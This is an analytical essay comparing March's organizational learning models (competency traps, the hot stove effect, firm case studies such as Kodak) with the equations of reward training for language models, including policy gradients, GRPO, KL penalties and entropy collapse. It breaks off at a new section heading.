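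Suppose one organization has learned to work better and more reliably, with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. Another is worse on average and more erratic, with a mean of −0.5 and a variance of 2. Averaging Φ(y)^N over each organization's possible scores gives its chance of coming first:

| Rivals | Same distribution as the rivals | Better and more reliable | Worse and more erratic |
|---|---|---|---|
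| 1 | 50% | 67% | 39% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 0.06% | 2.1% |

The reliable organization has a clear advantage against one rival, but against ten it is slightly worse off than if it had never improved. Against a hundred, its chance of finishing first is about one seventeenth of an ordinary competitor's, while the erratic organization's chance is about twice an ordinary competitor's. With a single rival, a higher mean always helps and variance does not affect which organization is favored. Variance matters more as the number of rivals grows, and in the limit the mean becomes irrelevant. Similar arithmetic applies to language models when only the best of many sampled answers counts.

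Learning can hurt an organization in such a contest, depending on which results the learning eliminates. If standard procedures prevent only disasters, the organization is less likely to finish last and no less likely to finish first, but if they also prevent unusual successes, its average performance can rise while its chance of winning falls. March suspected that extra data and more detailed analysis often increase the reliability of decisions faster than their quality. He also argued that several independent projects may beat one coordinated effort, even if their average result is worse. Variability is a disadvantage, however, when the aim is to avoid finishing last.

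Organizations do not learn in this model, since March sets the means and variances himself. The model shows how greater reliability can hurt an organization in competition, but not how an organization becomes too reliable. It also suggests why exploration might survive. Organizations with low average performance can improve their chances of winning by taking more risk, and stronger rivals may then have to do the same. March saw this as a force against the tendency of experience to eliminate exploration, at least where finishing near the top matters a great deal.

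## Evidence from firms and laboratory groups

Much of the evidence for competency traps in real firms consists of cases roughly like this one: a company stays with an old method and then goes bankrupt. Such evidence is weaker than it seems, because the company might have failed anyway, or the new method might never have been profitable. Unlike someone who writes a simulation, someone who reads a company's archive has to guess what the neglected method would have yielded after enough practice.

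### Banks and patents

Thousands of retail banks operated in Illinois at some time between 1900 and 1993, providing a large sample with a clear outcome, which is whether each bank failed. A bank that faces competition looks for ways to improve. If it finds them, its rivals have to improve too, which puts pressure back on the first bank. Evolutionary theorists call this the Red Queen. The process should make a bank stronger, but only if what it learned still applies. Lessons from competition decades ago may fit a banking market that no longer exists and leave the bank skilled at the wrong things.

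The banks' failure rates fit this account. Recent experience of competition was associated with a lower risk of failure, and older experience with a higher one. Banks that had faced many different generations of rivals were also more likely to fail.

Weak banks fail early, so those with long histories of competition should be sturdier. This survivor bias would tend to hide the harm from old experience, which makes the finding of harm more convincing. But the estimates are based on each bank's history of exposure to rivals, and they don't measure which methods a bank used, how skilled it was at them, or what better method it neglected. The competency trap is therefore an interpretation of the pattern, and other ways a bank can become outdated would produce much the same pattern.

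In *Process Management and Technological Innovation* (2002), Mary Benner and Michael Tushman compared firms' ISO 9000 certificates with their patents over twenty years in the paint and photography industries. A firm earns a certificate by writing down its processes and satisfying an outside registrar that it follows them. Benner and Tushman measured how far each patent built on knowledge the firm had used in earlier patents.

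In photography, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, more certificates were associated with significantly fewer patents based entirely on knowledge new to the firm. Even moderately novel patents, which relied on familiar knowledge for up to about 40 percent of their content, were replaced by patents that relied on it for 80 percent or more. The effect in paint was weaker but in the same direction.

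Managers who had already decided to cut costs might have sought certificates and dropped speculative research to save money, so the certificates may not have caused the fall in novel patents. The fall also matters only if the novelty was valuable. It probably was in photography, where digital sensors were about to replace film. Paint makers were mostly trying to lower costs and use less solvent, so they may have been right to rely on familiar knowledge.

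*Dynamic or static capabilities*, a later study of photography, partly addresses this problem by comparing established photography firms with entrants from other industries. It covers a decade of the shift to digital technology and counts new products instead of patents. Greater use of ISO 9000 practices was associated with a weaker response to new generations of digital technology, especially among established firms. If these practices simply slowed product development, they should have slowed both groups about equally. The difference suggests that skill in the old technology was part of the cause, as a competency trap requires.

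Experience can also do harm by making managers overrate their skill. Zollo (2005), in *Superstitious Learning Revisited*, calls this a confidence trap. An organization in a competency trap is good at its old method, whereas one in a confidence trap only believes it is. Zollo expected confidence traps where results are hard to judge, as with corporate mergers, because managers may then treat the number of mergers they have done as a sign of their skill.

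In a sample of US bank mergers, acquisitions performed worse when managers rated their earlier ones as more successful. Luck alone could produce this pattern, since an ordinary result tends to follow an unusually good run. Zollo therefore tested whether the link grew stronger as managers gained experience, and found that it did. Varied experience weakened the effect, and so did writing down the lessons of past mergers. The benefit of written lessons is in slight tension with the ISO 9000 results, where written procedures were associated with less novelty. Both findings could be right, because a written record may correct managers' inflated opinion of a routine and still make the routine harder to abandon.

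### Polaroid and Kodak

Polaroid and Kodak both took up digital photography early, although they are the standard examples of companies that were too good at film to do so.

Polaroid set up a digital imaging group in 1981. By 1989 it was spending more than 40 percent of its research and development budget on digital imaging, and by 1996 about two thirds, according to Davies's lecture slides, *Technology and Strategy*. It had a prototype digital camera in 1992, according to Digitalkameramuseum's *Polaroid PDC-2000*, but did not announce the product until 1996, at a price of roughly $3,000 to $5,000. In 1997 more than 90 percent of the company's revenue still came from established products.

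Tripsas and Gavetti (2000), in *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, trace Polaroid's problem to its managers' beliefs, which guided what the company searched for and therefore which abilities it developed. The managers believed that a photography company makes its money on film and hardly any on cameras, but digital cameras use no film. So although Polaroid had some fifteen years of practice in digital technology, it had very little practice in making a profit from it. One could call this a competency trap in business models rather than technology. But a study of one company can't show how well Polaroid would have done under managers with different beliefs.

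Kodak fits the theory even less well. Vinokurova and Kapoor (2022), in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, reviewed the company's internal documents and interviewed 27 people involved in its decisions. In 1978, Kodak forecast that digital photography would replace film in the 2000s. From the 1980s, it gave digital technology its own business units, and it later hired two chief executives from outside. It had the top market share in digital cameras in the mid-2000s and filed for bankruptcy in 2012.

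Vinokurova and Kapoor conclude that inertia is an incomplete and inaccurate explanation of what happened at Kodak. They point to three conditions that made it hard for the company to persevere: its leaders wanted digital products to be as profitable as film, nobody knew which digital products customers would want, and film kept growing through most of the 1990s, which made everything else look poor by comparison. Kodak changed chief executives often and moved from one strategy to another. *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025) also describes Kodak's wider search for new business, which included office copiers and pharmaceuticals.

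This looks more like a failure trap than a success trap. Kodak judged new ventures against the profits from film, so almost all of them disappointed, and it tried something else before practice could improve the results. But Benner and Tushman had suggested in 2002 that Kodak might have responded slowly because it was trying to exploit its expertise in film. If the same bankruptcy can illustrate either trap, it isn't strong evidence for either. The interviews may also be biased, because the interviewees had spent an average of 24 years at Kodak and have reason to remember the company as trying hard.

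Studying only the firms that survive can also make exploration look more profitable than it is. Suppose 100 firms bet on something new and 100 refine what they already do. Ten of the first group survive, each worth 50, and sixty of the second survive, each worth 20. Among survivors, the firms that explored are worth two and a half times as much as those that refined. But averaged over all the firms that started, counting failed firms as worth nothing, exploring yields 5 and refining yields 12. Levinthal and March observe that organizations distort their own past in a similar way, because they prefer to tell stories about explorations that succeeded.

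### Hot stoves in the laboratory

The hot stove effect is easier to test than the competency trap, because an experimenter can show people what they missed. Fetchenhauer and Dunning had participants watch short videos of strangers and decide whether to trust each one in a game with money. Participants generally underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were. Some participants then learned how every stranger would have behaved, while others learned this only about the strangers they had trusted. Those who learned about every stranger became less cynical than the others. This is good evidence for the hot stove effect, because the two groups differed only in the feedback they received.

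Denrell cites further experiments on risky choices, and field data on how much risk executives take, which the effect has been used to explain. The field data are harder to interpret, because an executive who becomes cautious after a bad experience may have learned something true about the risk. The effect probably also occurs in online reviews, because buyers avoid products with poor early reviews, which leaves few people to correct the unfair ones.

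Showing people what they missed would not test a competency trap in the same way, because the experimenter could not show what a neglected method would yield after a year of practice unless some participants had practiced it for that long.

### Keeping people apart

In March's simulations, members who were slow to adopt the official beliefs preserved useful disagreement. Fang, Lee and Schilling (2010) tried to preserve it through the organization's structure, dividing the members in March's model into small subgroups and varying the share of links that ran between groups. Long-run performance was best with a moderate number of these links, which left the groups mostly but not entirely isolated.

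Jo's one-fact version of March's model illustrates why this works. Suppose five members know the truth, everyone else is wrong, members learn fast (p = 0.9), and the code learns at a rate of 0.5. If all five belong to one organization, the truth spreads with a probability of about 0.61. If each belongs to a separate group with its own code, the truth takes hold in any one group with a probability of only 0.53, but in at least one of the five with a probability of 0.98. Separation therefore makes the truth more likely to survive somewhere, but it leaves nearly half the groups, on average, with the wrong answer until they have some contact with a group that has the right one.

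In a laboratory experiment, Derex and Boyd (2016) compared fully connected groups with partly connected groups of the same size on a task where people built new solutions out of earlier ones. Members of fully connected groups copied whoever was doing best, and their solutions soon became alike. The partly connected groups kept more variety and reached complex solutions that the fully connected groups never found.

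Lazer and Friedman (2007) simulated groups of people working on a difficult problem. Each person copied a neighbor who was doing better, or otherwise tried a small change of their own. The well-connected groups improved faster at first, but the poorly connected ones ended up with better solutions. In a fully connected group, a good solution reaches everyone in one round. If 16 people stand in a line and each sees only the next person on either side, it takes 15 rounds to get from one end to the other, and someone may find a better solution in the meantime.

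Mason and Watts (2012) tested the effect of network structure on groups of people. In 256 online games, groups of 16 searched for oil on a hidden map and saw where their network neighbors had drilled and how much they had earned. The problem had features that should have favored slow networks, but groups in which information traveled quickly did better. A researcher can make simulated agents follow the same rule in every network, but the human players explored more or less depending on the network they were in.

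The games in Mason and Watts's experiment lasted only 15 rounds. Well-connected groups also lead early in Lazer and Friedman's simulation, so a longer experiment might have ended differently. The task probably matters too. A player can find the best spot on a map without anyone else's help, whereas Derex and Boyd's participants had to combine solutions that a group of copiers would have abandoned. Keeping people apart seems to help when the best answer needs parts that look unpromising for a while, but Mason and Watts's experiment is evidence against recommending it to teams in general.

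### Exploring more when the world changes

Posen and Levinthal (2012) simulated a learner choosing among options whose payoffs could shift, and found that under some conditions the best response to change was to concentrate more on existing knowledge. Managers are often told to explore more when their industry is changing, because what they know is losing its value, but Posen and Levinthal point out that change also reduces the value of whatever they discover next.

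Suppose finding a better option means giving up 10 points, and that option then yields 2 more points per period until conditions change. If conditions have a 2 percent chance of changing each period, the discovery lasts 50 periods on average and adds 100 points. If the chance is 50 percent, it lasts two periods on average and adds 4 points, for a net loss of 6.

This seems to contradict Jo's version of March's model, in which faster change called for more turnover. Both results come from simulations, but exploration sacrifices more in Posen and Levinthal's model, where the learner gives up a payoff whenever it tries something doubtful, than in March's, where the organization usually loses very little by replacing a long-serving member. Whether a changing world calls for more exploration therefore depends on how much each attempt sacrifices and how long a discovery stays useful.

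### Separate units for exploration

*Exploitation, Exploration, and Process Management* (Benner and Tushman, 2003) recommends that companies protect exploratory work from the procedures that make their routine work efficient. An organization that does both kinds of work, usually in separate units under the same senior managers, is called ambidextrous. In such an organization, the factory can keep following its ISO 9000 manuals while the people looking for new products are exempt from them.

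Charles O'Reilly and Michael Tushman provided some support for the idea in 2004, when they compared 35 attempts to launch breakthrough innovations. About nine in ten of the attempts with an ambidextrous structure reached their goals, compared with a quarter of those run within existing departments and none of those run by cross-functional teams or by teams without management support. The differences are large, but the structures were not assigned at random. Senior managers may have given separate units, and their own attention, to the projects that already looked most promising.

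There is also evidence that firms' financial performance peaks at an intermediate share of exploration. This does not show whether exploration needs its own unit, and Kodak had separate digital units for decades. Levinthal and March doubted in advance that separation would be enough. They expected new venture units to keep exploiting whatever they had started with, leaving the company with "a variety of uncoordinated exploitation."

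Another way to combine exploration and exploitation is to do them in turn. Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, looked for this pattern in the careers of 2,128 artists, 4,337 film directors and 20,040 scientists. They used auction prices, film ratings or citations to locate each person's hot streak, a run of unusually successful work. They then used entropy to measure how varied the person's styles or topics were.

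Entropy was higher than expected before a hot streak and fell sharply once it began. Exploration followed by focus raised the chance of a hot streak over the baseline by 20.5 percent for artists, 13.8 percent for directors and 19.2 percent for scientists. The chance fell below the baseline when either exploration or focus occurred without the other. Scientists did not usually settle on their most recent topic, or on the most cited or most popular one they had tried, which suggests that they were choosing among what they had found.

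The order of events does not establish causation. People who happen to make a discovery have good reason to keep working on it, so they would look focused because they were succeeding. Still, the careers show that a rapid fall in entropy can accompany someone's best work.

### Incentives, beliefs and promotion

Levinthal and March sort the ways of sustaining exploration into four categories: incentives, structure, beliefs and selection. They argue for each from general principles and earlier research but do not test any of them.

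The case for incentives is that rivals can copy a successful discovery, while the firm that made it bears the whole cost of the search. Each firm therefore does best to wait for the others, and firms explore too little overall. A patent helps by giving the discoverer a temporary monopoly. Within a company, it may be easier to protect people from the consequences of failure than to offer enormous rewards for success.

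Rewards also have to be based on something that can be counted. Benner, quoted by Knowledge at Wharton, gives the example of a company that judges its progress by the number of patents it applies for. The company may well end up with more patents that are less original than its earlier ones.

Their suggestions about structure include making the organization somewhat worse at exploitation, for example by socializing new members more slowly. A company that forgets old solutions, or fails to pass them on, will also try new things by accident. They admit that most of these experiments will be foolish.

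Beliefs affect risk taking mainly through targets. Studies cited by Levinthal and March find that people slightly above their target avoid risk, while people below it take more risk unless they have fallen so far that their survival is at stake. A target based on an organization's own past performance stays close to its current performance, which encourages caution. Most organizations fall below a target based on the best performers in their industry, which makes them more willing to take risks. Kodak's history shows the danger of this second kind of target, although its standard came from its own film business.

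Selection refers to who gets promoted. Suppose managers' results are the sum of ability and luck, each with a standard deviation of 1. The top tenth of managers will have past results about 2.5 points above average, but half of that was luck, so their future results will average only about 1.2 points above, though they are likely to expect 2.5. Promoting them fills senior positions with people who underestimate risk. This may offset the caution that success otherwise brings, and Levinthal and March think a population of organizations can benefit from such overconfidence even when it ruins most of the overconfident. Zollo's study of bank mergers suggests how overconfidence harms the individual firm.

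Of these remedies, showing learners the results of the options they rejected has the best evidence, because the experiment on trust changed only the feedback. This remedy treats the hot stove effect, but it would not give learners the practice that a competency trap prevents. Partial isolation has the next best evidence, with one experiment in its favor and another that went against the closely related idea of sparse networks. The evidence for separate exploring units and for exploring before exploiting is observational, and Kodak is a serious counterexample to separate units. The evidence on slow socialization, turnover and the right amount of exploration in a changing world still comes mainly from simulations.

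## The equations of reward training compared with March's models

The simplest equations of reward training describe a choice among a few options, each with a score that training raises or lowers. They are simple enough to compare with March's models term by term. Without modification, they produce a loss of variety, but they omit the assumption that a method earns more reward with practice. A competency trap depends on that assumption, so it must be added to the equations for a fair comparison.

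### One step of the gradient

Each option i has a score z, called a logit, and the softmax rule turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j)

Raising one option's logit by a small amount d raises its own probability by p_i(1 − p_i)d and lowers each other option's probability by p_i p_j d. Adding up the effects on reward, the average reward changes by d × p_i × (r_i − average reward). Policy-gradient training moves each logit in proportion to its effect on the average, so

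change in logit = step size × probability × (reward − average reward)

The formula includes the probability because the model learns from the options it samples. If it picks one option six times as often as another, that option gets six times as many updates.

Suppose a model uses method A 60 percent of the time, B 10 percent and C 30 percent. A and B are always right and earn 1, while C is always wrong and earns 0. The average reward is 0.7, and a step of size 1 has these effects:

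| Method | Reward | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.600 | +0.18 | 0.675 |
| B | 1 | 0.100 | +0.03 | 0.097 |
| C | 0 | 0.300 | −0.21 | 0.228 |

B's probability falls even though B is always right. Its logit rises, but A's rises six times as much, and the probabilities must sum to 1. The gap then widens by itself. If training continues in small steps until the model is right 99 percent of the time, A ends at about 0.96 and B at about 0.03, so the odds of A over B grow from 6:1 to 33:1.

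The natural gradient, a different update, avoids this. It corrects for the way logits translate into probabilities, which removes the probability from the formula, so the change is just step size × reward. After one step of size 1, A is at 0.740, B at 0.123 and C at 0.136, and the odds of A against B stay at 6 to 1. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) describes this update as the prototype for many practical algorithms, including PPO. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* proves a similar result for an ideal update that stays close to the current policy, where the probabilities of answers with the same reward all grow by the same factor.

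Even with perfect information about rewards, what happens to B depends on the update rule. Neither rule describes a language model exactly, because the model's answers share weights and don't each have their own logit.

### What a group of samples leaves out

Real training also lacks perfect information, because it gets rewards only for the answers it samples. If an option has probability 0.01, the chance that a group of 8 answers doesn't include it is 0.99^8, or about 0.92. With a group of 64, the chance is still about 0.53.

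A missed option suffers only if the group leads to an update, and under GRPO a group whose answers are all right or all wrong does not. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, worked out how often a group of N answers triggers an update and misses a rare correct option:

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

Here μ is the chance that an answer is correct and τ is the chance that it is the rare correct one. With μ at 0.25 and τ at 0.01, the probability that a group produces an update but misses the rare correct answer is 0.36 for groups of 2, 0.82 for 8, 0.84 for 16, 0.53 for 64 and 0.08 for 256. The risk is highest for mid-sized groups because small groups often produce no update and very large ones usually include the rare answer.

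In their analysis, an unsampled option's logit falls whenever the sampled answers earned a positive reward overall. If a group contains A and C but not B, which can easily happen with 8 samples, a step of comparable size lowers B's probability from 0.100 to 0.085. The total probability of a correct answer still rises, from 0.70 to 0.77. In Denrell's hot stove models, by contrast, a learner's opinion of an option does not change when it doesn't try that option.

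Plyusov and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with different group sizes. The last column gives the average drop in log-likelihood for correct answers that were already unlikely under the original model.

| Group size | Pass@1, mathematics | Pass@256, mathematics | Loss for rare correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 36.4 | 71.1 | 0.44 |
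| 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 38.4 | 67.5 | 0.66 |
| 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 | 0.52 |

The dip in the middle has the shape that the formula predicts, though the formula doesn't give the group size at which it should occur. Their explanation for the good result at size 2 is that the policy changes slowly because so few groups lead to an update. This fits less well, because that model's pass@1 had already risen from 10.9 to 36.2, most of the way to the best score in the table.

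Coverage can also fall when there are no alternative solutions to miss. Plyusov and colleagues trained models to navigate mazes in which only one sequence of moves counted as correct, and pass@k at large k could still fall. No maze had a second solution to forget, so the loss must have come from mazes that the models had become less likely to solve.

### Committing too early

The natural gradient does not disadvantage B when rewards are exact, but with sampled rewards it can settle permanently on an inferior option. Mei and colleagues prove that this can happen for a single choice among options with fixed, positive rewards. They consider a learner that happens to sample the same option repeatedly, and calculate how fast its probability of sampling any other option shrinks.

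Suppose the chance of trying something else starts at 1/2. If it shrinks to 1/3, 1/4 and so on with each repeat of the same choice, the learner has only a 1 percent chance of going 99 draws without trying something else, and it is certain to do so eventually. The ordinary softmax gradient shrinks the chance at about this rate. If each repeat halves the chance instead, the learner has a 29 percent chance of never trying anything else. The natural gradient also shrinks the chance exponentially, but a smaller step reduces the risk. If each repeat cuts the chance by only a tenth, the risk falls to 0.3 percent.

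Mei and colleagues call the loop between sampling and updating a "vicious circle." They prove a trade-off for a broad class of methods that have no outside information about which option is best. Such a method can be certain of reaching the best option or have some chance of converging faster than 1/t, where t is the number of updates, but not both.

What the policy learns also depends on the target subtracted from the reward. When every reward is positive and no target is subtracted, sampling any option, even a poor one, raises its probability. With a target between the best and second-best rewards, only the best option gains probability when sampled, and the natural gradient finds it with certainty. With a target above the best reward, every option loses probability when sampled, and the policy never settles. The first and last cases closely resemble Levinthal and March's success trap and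 failure trap, respectively, and differ only in the target.

GRPO's target is the group's average reward, so it follows the policy's own performance, much as the target did in the 1981 model of organizational search. If a policy always uses one method, that method gets no net reinforcement on average, because its own results set the target. This makes GRPO less prone to this kind of lock-in than a rule that reinforces every positive result.

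Later proofs give more favorable results for the ordinary softmax gradient. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) shows that in a bandit problem (a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs), it reaches the best option with a constant step size. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the guarantee to step sizes of any magnitude. But both guarantees are about endless training. The 2024 paper calls the exploration "weak" and leaves good performance in finite time as an open problem. Both proofs also concern options whose average payoffs don't improve with practice.

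### Which entropy is lost

For small updates, the change in entropy has a simple approximation, which Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, take from earlier work:

change in entropy ≈ −covariance(log probability, change in logit)

Entropy falls when the options that are already likely gain the most. In the example with A, B and C, the formula predicts a fall of 0.08 bits, and the actual fall is 0.10 bits, from 1.30 to 1.20. If B had been the only right answer, the formula would have predicted a rise of 0.03 bits.

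Reinforcing successful answers lowers entropy only if those answers were already common. They usually are, since a pretrained model tends to favor correct answers, but rewarding a rare success spreads the distribution out. A common account of entropy collapse omits this condition. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma writes that raising the probability of successful answers lowers entropy by definition, and describes a loop in which the narrower model finds fewer new successes and training then reinforces an even smaller set.

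*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar formula to individual tokens. Rewarding a likely token or punishing an unlikely one lowers entropy, and rewarding an unlikely token or punishing a likely one raises it. In the paper's training runs, the updates that lowered entropy consistently outweighed those that raised it. The formula treats each token's logit as independent, which isn't true of a real network.

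Yu and colleagues also split the entropy over whole answers into parts:

total = uncertainty about right or wrong + success rate × variety among right answers + failure rate × variety among wrong answers

In the example, uncertainty about whether an answer is right falls by about 0.11 bits, slightly more than total entropy does. Variety among the right answers also falls, from 0.59 to 0.54 bits, but right answers are now more common, so the contribution of this variety to total entropy rises slightly. An engineer who watched only total entropy would therefore see a model becoming more reliable and would miss B's decline.

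Entropy can fall even if no answer is better than any other. Suppose two answers are equally likely and equally good, and a chance run of samples moves the probability of one to 0.6 or 0.4. Its probability is still 0.5 on average, but entropy drops from 1 bit to 0.97 in both cases. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* proves, under a condition on the shape of the entropy curve, that such noise lowers expected entropy when a model repeatedly trains on its own samples and every sample gets the same reward. The result holds even if training punishes every sample. This drift involves no success or skill, so it can't be a competency trap. It more closely resembles March's 1991 model, in which members of an organization can come to agree without ever testing a belief.

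### What a KL penalty aims for

With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy follows the exponential formula given earlier, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one option to another must bring no gain, so reward − β × log(probability / reference probability) must be the same for every option. For any two options this gives

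log(p_1 / p_2) = log(reference p_1 / reference p_2) + (r_1 − r_2) / β

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that if two answers earn the same reward, their odds at the optimum are the same as in the reference model, however strong the penalty. A and B would stay at 6 to 1, because the penalty prevents B's share from either shrinking or growing relative to A's. Without a penalty, the average reward is the same however the policy divides its correct answers between A and B, so the division depends on the update rule and on luck.

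Unequal rewards have a much larger effect, which depends only on the reward gap divided by β. A gap of 0.1 with β at 0.01 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward option by about 22,000, as does a gap of 1 with β at 0.1. If the gap is 0.1 and β is 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, the factor has 44 digits. A slight preference in a reward model can therefore remove almost all variety, even when training does what its objective specified. That kind of collapse isn't a competency trap, because the policy has found the option with the highest reward.

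A weak penalty can also make the optimal policy more likely to give a better answer that is rare under the reference model. In one of their examples, an answer with a reward of 0.75 has a reference probability of about 1.7 percent, and an answer with a reward of 1 has about 0.26 percent. The optimal policy gives the better answer more often than the familiar one only when the penalty weight β is below roughly 0.13.

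With exact rewards, n natural gradient steps of size η from the reference model, taken without a penalty, produce the policy that is optimal under a KL penalty with coefficient β = 1/(nη). Longer training therefore acts like a weaker penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* likewise finds that, under idealized learning, the log odds between two outcomes change linearly over training.

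Changing the kind of penalty doesn't remove the pressure. Some methods use the forward KL divergence, which measures the distance from the reference model to the policy instead of the reverse. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that a large enough reward gap still concentrates the policy on one strategy under this penalty. The effect is milder, though. If two strategies start out equally likely, with a reward gap of 0.1 and β at 0.01, the worse one keeps nearly 5 percent of the probability, compared with about one part in 22,000 under the usual penalty. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes a penalty that compares only the total probabilities of right and wrong answers, and finds that it doesn't affect how probability is divided among the right answers.

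These optima also depend on the model being able to represent the ideal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a real network often can't produce only correct answers while keeping all of them in the reference proportions. For such a network, the paper makes the qualitative prediction that under a weak penalty, even a small gain in accuracy outweighs any loss of variety, so training favors a narrower policy.

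### Adding practice

In all of these equations, the reward for an option does not depend on how often the model has used it. But the reward for a problem-solving method can rise with use, because carrying out the method takes many tokens and the model can get better at producing them.

Suppose the policy first chooses between an old and a new method and then carries out its choice. The old method works 60 percent of the time and can't improve, while the new one could eventually work almost always. Let x be the probability of choosing the new method and q its current success rate, with one logit controlling each. The ordinary gradient then gives two updates, both multiplied by the step size:

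change in the logit for choosing the new method = x(1 − x)(q − 0.6)

change in the logit for succeeding with it = x × q(1 − q)

The model shifts away from the new method as long as q is below 0.6. Its skill at the new method grows in proportion to x, so the less it uses the method, the more slowly that skill improves. Levitt and March described this loop.

The loop does more harm from some starting points than from others. In both cases below, the model chooses the new method 20 percent of the time at first, and the step size is 1.

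| Initial success with the new method | Lowest probability of choosing it | Steps until it matches the old method |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.6% | About 115 |
| 5% | 0.0005% | About 1 million |

The new method has the same potential in both cases, but with a weaker start it takes nearly ten thousand times longer to become dominant. At its low point in the weaker case, only about one in 3,000 groups of 64 answers would contain any attempt with the new method. With exact gradients it does eventually become dominant, as expected from the convergence proofs, but a training run of practical length would stop long before then, and the policy would appear stuck at 60 percent to its developers.

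So reward training can in principle produce a real competency trap, as defined at the start of this comparison. But the example depends on the two methods using separate skills. If practice with the old method also improved the model's skill with the new one, q would rise even when the model rarely used the new method, and the trap might never form.

### Comparing the assumptions

| Assumption | In the models of organizations | In reward training | Fit |
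|---|---|---|---|
| Practice raises skill | A method pays more as the organization uses it | Missing if each answer has a fixed reward; present if training improves the steps of a method | Good for long answers, poor for short ones |
| Information comes only from what the learner tries | The learner never sees the results of neglected options | Only sampled answers earn rewards, and unsampled ones can lose probability as well | Good |
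| Shared beliefs | Members and the code copy one another over many periods | One set of weights produces every answer | Poor within one run |
| Changing reality | Facts reverse, and newcomers bring fresh beliefs | Correct answers usually stay fixed during a run, but tasks change between stages of training | Partial |

GRPO looks at first like March's 1991 model, with the weights as the organizational code and the sampled answers as the members. The code learns from members whose beliefs are more accurate than its own, and GRPO reinforces answers that score above average. Frequency matters in both, because the code follows the majority view among those more accurate members and GRPO reinforces a common correct method more often than a rare one.

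The likeness doesn't go much further. March's members hold their own beliefs for a while, whereas the answers in a group are all drawn from one distribution, and the next group comes from the updated weights. This is like a firm whose staff all adopt the official view at the end of every day. In Jo's formula, a true belief has only one chance to enter the code when copying is instant. A policy doesn't rule out options so completely, because a softmax never reduces an option's probability to zero. Separate training runs are a better match for March's members, or for partly isolated groups, but only if the runs differ and developers combine what the runs learn.

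March's members begin with random beliefs, while a pretrained language model may already choose A six times as often as B before reward training begins. Apparent lock-in after reward training may therefore be a preference left over from pretraining.

A language model's methods share weights, so practice with one affects the others. Learning to multiply more accurately helps with every method that involves multiplication, which makes a competency trap less likely. But a habit learned on one kind of problem can also carry over to another where it fails. The equations give each option its own logit and so leave out this sharing, which means experiments are needed to find out which effect is stronger.

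Parallel sampling makes it easier to try alternatives. A firm usually has to give up some of its present output to try a new method, whereas a training program can sample 64 answers to a question and discard most of them. But the answers all come from the same policy, and if that policy is narrow, all 64 can use the same method.

Developers can also return a model to an earlier state, which no firm can do with its staff and procedures. *Long-MDR* describes a procedure that detects a collapse, restores the last checkpoint saved before it, and resumes training with a lower learning rate and a stronger entropy bonus. Mei and colleagues show the value of running the same training several times and keeping the best result. If each run has a 30 percent chance of getting stuck, and the runs fail independently, the chance that all of five runs get stuck is about 0.2 percent. Runs that begin from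 the same pretrained model may share its blind spots, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

Writers on AI have borrowed March's vocabulary more than his models. *Knowledge Activation*, for example, applies his warning to agents' written skills, not to reward training. Verma reaches the loop of success and narrowing from the mechanics of training alone. No one seems to have published a direct comparison of March's equations with those of reward training.

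### Four predictions

If a model gets stuck because it commits to a method too early, larger updates should raise reward faster at first but leave more runs with an inferior method at the end. Runs with different random seeds should also settle on different methods. If the model is instead moving toward the optimum of its objective, larger updates should get it there sooner without changing where it ends up. A fair test needs to give slow runs enough time, because a slow learner stopped early will also look stuck.

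Rewarding a weaker method first should make a model more likely to keep it, even after a better method that earns more reward becomes available. A little practice with the better method before reward training should reverse this, as the step from 5 to 20 percent did in the example. This test can also distinguish a competency trap from a hot stove effect. If the model has merely undervalued a method that already works, a few extra samples should revive it. If the model lacks practice with the method, extra samples will mostly fail, and only sustained training will help. If neither works, the model was probably never able to learn the better method.

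The longer a model trains on tasks that favor one method, the more slowly it should adapt when the tasks start to require another. Suppose training favored method A, but now only method B is correct. If B still has a probability of 0.1, the next step of size 1 raises its logit by 0.09. If earlier training has pushed that probability down to 0.001, the same step raises the logit by only 0.001. In March's model, an organization without newcomers fails in a similar way when reality changes, because nobody in it still disagrees with the organizational code. Faster adaptation after longer training would instead suggest that shared skills matter more than lost variety.

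Reward training should help most when a model gets one attempt, and help less or even do harm when only the best of many attempts counts. Suppose method A solves 80 percent of problems and method B solves the other 20 percent. A model that uses A 60 percent of the time and B 10 percent has a pass@1 of 50 percent and a pass@64 of almost 100 percent. If training moves it to 98 percent A and 0.1 percent B on every problem, pass@1 rises to 78 percent and pass@64 falls to 81 percent. The losses should fall mostly on problems that need an unusual method. This pattern would be weaker evidence for a competency trap than the results on early success, because any process that narrows the policy could produce it, including an objective that favors A for good reasons.

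## Entropy and stalled learning in controlled training runs

Entropy falls early in most RLVR runs, and accuracy usually levels off at about the same time. This timing fits two explanations. Many papers conclude that the fall in entropy causes the plateau, because a model that has become certain stops trying alternatives. But the model may simply have learned most of what it could, which would also lower entropy, since a model that makes fewer mistakes is more certain. The best way to tell these explanations apart is to change entropy on purpose and see where accuracy ends up.

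### How early entropy falls

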